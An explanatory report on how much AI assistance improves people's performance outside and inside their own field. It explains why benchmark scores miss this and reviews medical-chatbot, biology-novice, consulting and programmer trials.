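# How much AI helps people outside their own field, and why benchmark scores do not measure it

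## What uplift means and what a benchmark score measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do very well on written tests of professional knowledge. They get nearly perfect marks on medical licensing exams, according to *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that the leading model of 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virus experiments. These scores do not measure how much better someone with no training in medicine or virology would do with the same model than with a search engine alone.

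Researchers use "uplift" to mean the difference between how well people perform a task with AI access and how well they perform it without, all else equal. Uplift can be zero or negative. A benchmark score does not measure it, because the model takes the test without a person involved.

### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and a benchmark score is the share of them that a model gets right when it works alone. Usually a program sends the model each question in the same wording, collects the answer and compares it with a key. When Zhang and colleagues ran models alone on their multiple-answer biology tests, each question came with four to ten statements, and the model had to pick out every true one. Somebody had already decided what the problem was, which facts mattered and what a complete answer would look like. A person with a sick child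 or a failed experiment has to make those decisions first, and then decide whether to believe the reply.

Benchmarks are popular because they are cheap and quick, and they put every model through the same test. Trials with people have none of these advantages. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who run such trials. One complained that reviewers ask for results on another model as if the study could simply be rerun, when it would need a new group of participants. But a high benchmark score does not imply that the model's users will do better on real tasks, as the glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states. It adds that scores can be inflated, for instance when test questions have leaked into a model's training data.

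A benchmark also doesn't measure how well people do without the model. If they already get 95% of the answers right with a search engine, even a perfect model can raise their score by at most five percentage points.

### Four quantities and four formulas

To work out uplift, and to see how much of a model's ability its users fail to get, a researcher needs four scores on the same task:

- C: non-experts with their ordinary resources, such as web search
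- T: the same people, or people like them, when they also have AI
- M: the model alone, with nobody using it
- E: trained specialists, with their resources stated

A benchmark score equals M only if the benchmark consists of the task in question. Answering licensing exam questions and responding to a parent's description of a rash are different tasks, so an exam score may be a poor estimate even of M.

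From these come four measures:

- absolute uplift = T − C
- relative uplift = T / C
- share of the expert gap closed = (T − C) / (E − C)
- loss in use = M − T

Measures of uplift can disagree with a benchmark, as in this invented example. On a set of cases marked out of 100, non-experts with a search engine average 40 (C) and specialists average 80 (E). Two models are available, and their makers have run each one alone on the same cases.

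| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone (M) | 90 | 75 |
| Non-experts with the model (T) | 45 | 60 |
| Absolute uplift (T − C) | 5 points | 20 points |
| Relative uplift (T / C) | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| Share of expert gap closed | 12.5% | 50% |
| Loss in use (M − T) | 45 points | 15 points |

In this made-up example, Model X scores 15 points higher than Model Y on the benchmark and, unlike Y, beats the specialists. But Y is the better choice for non-experts, because it closes half of the gap between them and the specialists, while X closes an eighth. A buyer could not have learned this from the M row. The example shows that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it does.

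Each measure has a weakness. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio T/C as the main one because it has no units and so allows comparison between tasks that use different scales. But the ratio depends heavily on where people start. A rise of 3 percentage points, from 1% to 4%, gives the same ratio of 4 as a rise of 60 points, from 20% to 80%. The ratio also depends on whether the researcher counts successes or errors. Moving from 90% right to 95% right gives a ratio of about 1.06 for successes but 0.5 for errors.

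At C = 0 the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability, since someone who could not do the task at all now can. But a small trial can produce a zero by luck. One trial they list, Anthropic's 2025 test on acquiring an infectious virus, had eight people in each condition, and no successes among eight people is weak evidence that nobody could succeed. Reporting the raw scores alongside the ratio mostly fixes this problem.

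The share of the gap closed is more intuitive, but interpreting it requires knowing the conditions under which the experts worked. Zhang and colleagues gave novices access to models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On their Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices without AI scored 0.104, novices with AI scored 0.413, and experts scored 0.310. Absolute uplift is therefore 0.309 and relative uplift is about 4. The share of the gap closed is 150%, which is above 100% because the novices with AI outscored the experts. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices could spend up to an hour and a half on a task. The novices' extra time may account for some of the 150%.

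Loss in use varied widely within the same study. On the pathogen test, the average model alone scored 0.411, about the same as novices with AI. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the models alone scored 0.492 and novices with AI scored 0.253, about half as high. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, novices with AI scored 0.278, above both the best single model (0.211) and the average model (0.107). The score of a model alone (M) is therefore not a ceiling on the score of people using AI (T), and M also depends on which model is chosen.

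Vaccaro and colleagues want every trial to include a condition in which the model works alone, because without it nobody can tell whether the people and the model achieved something together or the people just passed on the model's answer.

### The comparison behind the number

T − C is hard to measure because a person can do a task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it. We never observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the other case.

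A randomised controlled trial measures how much AI helps by assigning participants at random to a treatment group, which gets AI, or a control group, which does not. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, schooling and motivation, and also in traits that nobody thought to measure. If their scores then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the AI. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not is a poor substitute, because the first group may be younger, keener or already better at the task. Comparing the same people before and after they get AI is also a poor substitute, because people improve with practice anyway.

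People working "without AI" still have other resources. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, notes that the control group in safety testing usually keeps basic internet access. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub's Copilot arrived, so any measured benefit of Copilot is a benefit over autocomplete. Changing these ordinary resources changes C, and therefore uplift. In one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. The control group scored 0.582 and the group with AI 0.534, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper already provided much of the help that AI would otherwise have given, though they also report problems with the instructions for that task.

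In most trials, T averages over everyone who had access to AI, including people who hardly used it. Statisticians call the resulting difference the intent-to-treat effect. It is useful to an organisation deciding whether to offer a tool to its staff, since some of them will ignore it. The effect among people who actually used the tool is a separate quantity, and the *Principles and Guidelines* paper asks researchers to report both.

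### Reading a confidence interval

Any trial samples a limited number of people, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate that reflects this variation. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated the interval the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. More participants generally make the interval narrower. If an interval for T − C includes 0, or an interval for T/C includes 1, the data are compatible with no uplift. The interval accounts only for chance differences between samples, not for problems such as a badly chosen task or control participants who secretly used a chatbot.

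The main result in Zhang and colleagues is 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Their abstract describes novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval is for an odds ratio, and odds are successes divided by failures. After statistical adjustment, the novices' accuracy went from about 5% to a little over 17%, which makes T/C roughly 3.5. T/C and the odds ratio are close at low scores but differ more at higher ones. In the invented example, Model Y raises people's scores from 40 to 60, which is a relative uplift of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 2.25.

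An interval that includes "no effect" does not rule out an effect. In the trials that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring bioweapons, with and without its models of May 2025. The ratio was 2.5 with Claude Opus 4, which was statistically distinguishable from 1, and 1.7 with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which was not. A 70% improvement would matter, but the trial could not establish whether it was real. To claim that a model gives no meaningful help, researchers should, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set in advance.

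### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert is anyone without professional training in the task's field. This group is large and varied, so an average over all of its members would be hard to use.

Members of the public come with their own problem and whatever schooling they have. Novices are non-experts with little or no experience of the task and no related profession, like the film graduate who answered biology questions for Zhang and colleagues. The third group is professionals working outside their specialism. They vary in knowledge distance, which is how little their own field shares with the field of the task. A pharmacist who has to make a diagnosis comes from a near field, because she knows the vocabulary and would notice an absurd dose. A tax lawyer with the same patient comes from a far field, because he is used to handling documents carefully but knows almost no medicine.

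It is unclear whether uplift should rise or fall with distance from a person's own field. The pharmacist starts with a higher C, so she has less room to improve, but she may use more of what the model offers because she can recognise a good answer. The lawyer has more room to improve but is less able to check the model's answers.

The labels also depend on the task as much as on the person. Zhang and colleagues classed all 57 participants as biology novices, but 47 of them had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. Those 47 did the coding tasks, so their results may not carry over to people who are new to both biology and programming. Uplift may also depend on experience with AI. A specialist at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used a chatbot will probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use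 one.

In-domain assistance is help with work in a person's own specialism, such as a programmer gets from a coding assistant. Cross-domain assistance is help to a trained person working outside their specialism, such as a historian who uses the same assistant to analyse census data. For a specialist in her own field, C already equals E, so the expert gap is zero and the third measure, which divides by that gap, is undefined. A finding that AI makes programmers 20% faster therefore gives no estimate of how much it helps the historian.

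### Two senses of the word, and who needs the answer

In productivity research, "uplift" means any measurable gain in human performance from AI, whatever the purpose. In safety work it often implies risk. Vaccaro and colleagues study "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and the UK's AI Security Institute has likewise framed uplift studies around what bad actors could do. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, OpenAI seldom uses the word and has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The paper favors the term "treatment effect" because "uplift" assumes a positive effect. Paskov and colleagues keep "uplift" but concede that it is a misnomer, since some of these studies find no gain.

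The arithmetic is the same in both senses, but different decisions depend on different parts of it. An employer who wants marketing staff to do an analyst's work has to know whether T comes close enough to E. Health services exploring chatbots that advise the public first need to know whether T exceeds C at all, since patients already have search engines and their own judgment. A research funder might ask how far AI lets a scientist work in an unfamiliar discipline before the project has to hire someone from it. People who judge misuse risk, including the developers and regulators who decide on a model's release, care less about the average user than about the most capable and determined one. An average T of 45 would still worry them if one participant in twenty had scored 90.

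## How a model's knowledge is lost on the way to a non-expert's result

Loss in use (M − T) can build up at several points in a task. In one case from Bean and colleagues' trial, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. For a chatbot to help him, he has to notice which of his symptoms matter and describe them fully. The model then has to give a correct answer, which is the only step a benchmark tests. Finally, he has to recognise the correct answer among any wrong ones and follow it.

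| Step | What the student has to do | What a benchmark item supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing what matters | Realise that his stiff neck is relevant | The relevant facts, already selected |
| Stating the problem | Put those facts in a message without being asked | A complete statement and one clear question |
| Getting a correct answer | Nothing, since this is the model's part | Often a list of answer options |
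| Recognising the answer | Choose between the model's suggestions and his own hunch | An answer key, so nobody has to judge |
| Carrying it out | Leave the cinema and go to hospital | Nothing to carry out |

### What the test's author has already done

When a fact is missing from a person's message, it is hard to tell whether they overlooked it or didn't think it worth typing. Doctors get around both problems by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis based on the referral letter and the interview agreed with the one finally accepted.

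Test questions usually start after that interview, and their format affects the score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) looks at triage, deciding how urgently somebody needs care and where. It partly replicates a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. More natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and making the model reply with one of four letters caused failures in some cases. So a benchmark's format can also make a model look worse than it would be in use.

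Models can do badly when they have to collect the facts themselves. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) covers 32 models that could request clinical details one at a time. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and models that obtained more of the available facts tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). This doesn't prove that the extra facts raised the scores, since a model that reasons better may also ask better questions.

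A non-expert has no answer key to check a model's reply against. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) summarises a study whose participants rated accurate AI answers highest but rated inaccurate ones about the same as doctors' answers. Long replies also make it harder to decide what to do. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, gives the example of a reply that combines home care, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. Even if every part of such a reply is correct, the reader may not know whether to stay at home or go to hospital.

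Researchers know least about whether people act on the advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that experiments on following a chatbot's advice relied largely on what people intended to do. One exception is research by Cotte and colleagues, summarized in Xi (2026), *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*. They looked at patients' actual care as well as their intentions after using an AI symptom checker, and concluded that the checker promoted more appropriate use of healthcare.

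### Multiplying the steps

Suppose each step has some probability of success, given that the steps before it succeeded. The probability that all of them succeed is the product of these probabilities. With noticing and stating treated as one step:

success = P(problem stated fully) × P(answer correct) × P(answer adopted) × P(advice carried out)

In an invented example, 60% of users state their problem fully, and the model answers 95% of fully stated problems correctly. Of the users who get a correct answer, 70% adopt it, and 80% of those carry it out.

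0.6 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.32

So a model that is right 95% of the time produces a good result for about a third of its users. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Model correct 99% of the time | 0.33 |
| Model always correct | 0.34 |
| 90% of users adopt a correct answer | 0.41 |
| 80% of users state their problem fully | 0.43 |

Raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of its errors but helps only slightly more than one extra user in a hundred. A 10% increase in any factor raises the product by 10%, but a factor of 0.95 can grow by only about 5%, while a factor of 0.6 can grow by two-thirds. If the model were right only half the time, its step would have the most room for improvement.

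The formula is too simple, partly because people can succeed without completing the chain. They may already know the answer, or the model may guess correctly from incomplete information.

Multiplying the success rates of each step also gives the wrong result when those rates are averages from a mixed group of users. Suppose half the users have a 90% chance of stating the problem fully and a 90% chance of adopting a correct answer, and the other half have a 30% chance of each. Both averages are 60%, and multiplying them gives 36%. But 81% of the first half and 9% of the second half would manage both, which is 45% of all users.

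The most serious problem is that the model can affect the user's steps. A good chatbot can fill in an incomplete description by asking whether the headache came on suddenly. It can also give one clear recommendation instead of several. If a new model had an accuracy of 0.99 and its questions raised the share of fully stated problems to 0.8, the success rate would rise from 0.32 to 0.44, mostly because of the questions.

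### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, ran their trial between August and October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants read up to two scenarios, written as if the illness were their own. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions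 behind their choice. The conditions answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the same scenarios and questions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
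| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, so uplift was negative on that measure. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The paper's abstract understates this by reporting only that people with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Uplift was indistinguishable from zero for deciding what to do. About 43% of all responses on that measure were right, against 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

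The conversations allow a rough estimate of where the models' knowledge went. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or about 69% on average. The models working from the full text had managed 94.9%, so more than a quarter of their success disappeared during the conversation. Fewer than 34.5% of people then put a relevant condition in their final answer, which is at most half of 69%. As a chain:

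0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.34

By these numbers, more was lost after the model had named a relevant condition than before. But users had to separate right suggestions from wrong ones, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than the models at making this distinction.

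Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information that the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which limited the model's replies. One user justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

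The models also made mistakes of their own. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In another two, a model focused on a single term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the case. In the most alarming example, two GPT-4o users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, who had also said the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but the first user had also left out the sudden onset, which a doctor would have asked about.

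The usual tests could not have predicted any of this. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores on each scenario's questions had little relation to how well people did on that scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

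Simulated patients were a poor guide to how real people did. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, asking one of the three models for advice and then answering the same two questions. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real people. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing a course of action and no higher at naming conditions.

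The trial's limits could have biased the result in either direction. Participants were given their symptoms in writing, so they could notice them more easily than a patient who has to work out what counts as a symptom. But they earned £2.25 for role-playing an illness, and somebody in real pain may try harder. In CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, Ethan Goh of Stanford University says people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. All ten cases were also common conditions, for which search engines and the NHS website probably work best.

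In an earlier trial, the researchers entered the symptoms themselves, so the advice did not depend on how well users described them. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, recruited 600 people without medical training in Germany in March 2024. Each read a case written by a real patient, judged how urgent it was, read a finished piece of advice and then judged again. Advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app, raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, close to the app's own score of 19 out of 27 cases (70%). With advice from ChatGPT, accuracy barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%. It is unclear whether people disregarded good advice from ChatGPT or whether the advice was no better than their first guess. The result for Ada suggests that laypeople can use correct advice. In interviews with another 24 people, some said they felt overwhelmed by too much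 information, which may partly explain the difference between the two tools.

### Newer models and assistants that ask questions

The models in Bean and colleagues' trial were well over a year old when *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026. OpenAI told CNA Lifestyle that it had phased out the model used in the trial and that current ones are significantly better at health questions, citing internal data on errors. A co-author of the trial responded to this kind of objection in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, saying that newer versions seem to have the same problems in studies of patient triage.

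The strength of the objection depends on how newer models have improved. If they only know more medicine, the objection is weak for naming conditions, because the older models already scored 94.9% alone. It is stronger for choosing a course of action, where the older models scored 56.3% and had plenty of room to improve. It would be strongest if newer models were better at getting users to provide information they would otherwise leave out.

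In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four cases that start with a harmless-sounding message and become more worrying later. In one, a patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped his insulin. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask first reduced this to 0 of 12.

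The models could evidently ask questions, but they often gave advice first. Asking more questions didn't always lead them to the right one. In the vomiting case, none of the three models initially asked about chronic illness or medication, and only one did with the instruction. This was a small demonstration with scripted patients and one run per combination, so it doesn't measure how often real users would be harmed.

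Google has tested assistants that ask for context, using real users. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found in a blinded, randomised comparison that people rated such an assistant as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test, run in the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026. Both groups used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but one got a plain chatbot and the other got an assistant told to gather context, explain what to expect and help write a list of questions for the doctor. Afterwards, 73.8% of people with the structured assistant felt prepared for their appointment, compared with 57.0% of those with the plain chatbot. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design judged 67.2% of the structured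 assistant's conversations to be comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the plain chatbot's.

The model was the same in both groups, so the instructions probably account for much of this difference. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't measure uplift. After random assignment, the researchers also excluded 63% of the plain chatbot's conversations and 54% of the others, mostly because they were empty or not about health, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Patients can also feel prepared and still make a poor decision, and their ratings had no significant correlation with the clinicians'.

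Real patients can give an assistant enough information to suggest the right diagnosis when it interviews them. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and the final one was among its top three in 75%. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the researchers flagged one hallucination among the 98 conversations they analysed and had to clarify something in five.

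AMIE's 90% is well above the 69% of conversations in which the models in Bean and colleagues' study mentioned a relevant condition, but the figures aren't directly comparable. In the AMIE study, patients described their own symptoms, clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and a doctor watched every chat. The study also had no control group, and it scored AMIE's list rather than what patients concluded from it.

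*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial of an interviewing chatbot, this one with a control group. Researchers randomised patients to see a specialist with or without first using the chatbot, PreA. The main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication, so they don't show whether patients made better decisions on their own.

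None of these later studies combines a newer model, a control group with ordinary resources, and a score for correct decisions. Bean and colleagues plan similar studies in other countries and languages and over time, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026).

Losses as large as those in the Oxford trial are not inevitable. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomised 68 medical students to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The cases and the task differed from the Oxford trial's, so medical training may not explain the contrast. But medical students know which findings to report and can tell when a suggested diagnosis doesn't fit, and the Oxford participants lost most of the models' knowledge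 at those two steps.

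## What people gain from AI inside their own field

The rheumatology students were working in their own field. As with the pharmacist and the tax lawyer, more skilled people within a field have less room to improve but are better at directing and checking a model.

If how much AI helps people in their own field depends mostly on their room to improve, juniors should gain a lot and experts little. If it depends mostly on their ability to direct and check the model, experts should gain most, and juniors could end up worse off by accepting bad answers.

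An invented example shows how the balance can tip. A junior answers 40% of questions correctly alone, and a senior colleague answers 80%. Both then see a model's answer. When only one of the two answers is right, the junior can't tell which and picks at random, while the senior picks the right one 90% of the time. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, the share they get right with AI is:

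T = C × M + d × [C × (1 − M) + M × (1 − C)]

Here d is the chance of picking the right answer when only one is right, so it is 0.5 for the junior and 0.9 for the senior.

| How often the model is right | Junior with AI (40% alone) | Senior with AI (80% alone) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% (+25 points) | 95% (+15 points) |
| 50% | 45% (+5 points) | 85% (+5 points) |
| 30% | 35% (−5 points) | 80% (no change) |

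With a reliable model, the junior gains more than the senior. With an unreliable one, the junior does worse than before and the senior does about the same. The example does not include time spent checking, which can take experts a long time.

### Customer support

The best-known evidence that juniors gain most comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. A summary of the paper, *Generative AI at work* (2025), says the assistant was based on GPT-3, a model older than the first ChatGPT. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 working paper put the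 gain for novice and low-skilled agents at 34%.

The likely reason is that the assistant's suggestions were based on what the company's best agents did, so they helped newcomers but taught the best agents little. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, describe the assistant as trained on successful agents' conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation suggestive. If this explanation is right, the 34% partly reflects a tool built for that job, and a general chatbot might not help newcomers as much.

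Weaker agents also seem to follow AI suggestions more often. At Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, the weakest fifth of customer-service agents followed them 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the strongest fifth, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). The strongest agents may have been rejecting bad suggestions or ignoring good ones they didn't need.

It is unclear how far this pattern extends beyond simple work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, found that novices tend to benefit more on simple tasks, but the evidence is mixed on complex ones. More than 70% of the experiments it reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. The review also warns of "passive pasting", where workers hand in the model's output unchanged. In that case, T is roughly equal to M, and a junior's gain mostly reflects how good the model is.

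### Consultants and the jagged frontier

Even skilled people can do worse with AI on a task they can do without it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, *Organization Science*, March 2026) reports a 2023 trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The trial used GPT-4, which is now more than three years old.

Each consultant first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a guide to prompting it. About half (385) planned a new shoe and its launch through 18 short tasks, such as suggesting ideas, dividing customers into market segments and writing a press release. The other 373 advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received interview notes with details that changed the answer, although the spreadsheet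 they were given looked sufficient. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

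Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven limit of what AI can do a "jagged frontier". Two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it, so the person can't easily tell when to rely on the model. The frontier also moves, so a newer model might solve the brand case.

Most consultants without AI solved the brand case, so the consultants with AI probably knew enough to catch the model's mistake. But they spent less time on the case, 18% less with GPT-4 alone and 30% less with GPT-4 and the guide, so they may not have checked its answer carefully. The guide may have made their results worse, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

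A manager might not have noticed the mistakes either. Graders who hadn't seen the correct solution rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, whether they were right or wrong.

The trial shows that AI can help and harm people in the same job, but it doesn't show how often each happens. The researchers picked the tasks after testing which ones GPT-4 could handle, and included only one main task that it could not. The participants were also early in their careers, so more senior consultants might have been harder to mislead.

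On the shoe tasks, less skilled consultants again seemed to gain most. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants who scored in the bottom half on the first task improved by 31% with AI, compared with 11% for the top half. But these figures compare consultants' scores with AI to their own earlier scores, not to the control group's. People who score unusually low or high on one task tend to score closer to the average on the next, so some of the difference between 31% and 11% would probably have appeared without AI.

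### Experienced programmers

Experts can also lose time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

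Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The developers were free to stop using the AI, but they apparently didn't notice that it was slowing them down. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 75% of them said they read every line of AI-written code. Experts should check a model's work this carefully, but checking, correcting and discarding it took time. Some said the model lacked unwritten knowledge of the project, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older data.

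The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar, as one would expect if experts have little room to improve. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when code changes, estimated that a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on familiarity moderate and warn that the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about subsets of tasks.

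METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that can work through a programming task with little supervision. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, point towards a speedup:

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
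|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have added to the problem.

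Random assignment couldn't correct for the tasks that developers chose not to submit, because it only makes the submitted tasks comparable. Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks. Others used several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

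METR believes, partly from conversations with participants, that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster. It hasn't withdrawn the first result, which concerned older tools. But the first trial had the same problem to some extent. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. So the 19% slowdown applies to tasks that developers were willing to risk doing without AI, and it may not hold for the rest of their work.

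METR is considering several other designs. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce this selection, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the experiment would need more developers to detect an effect.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

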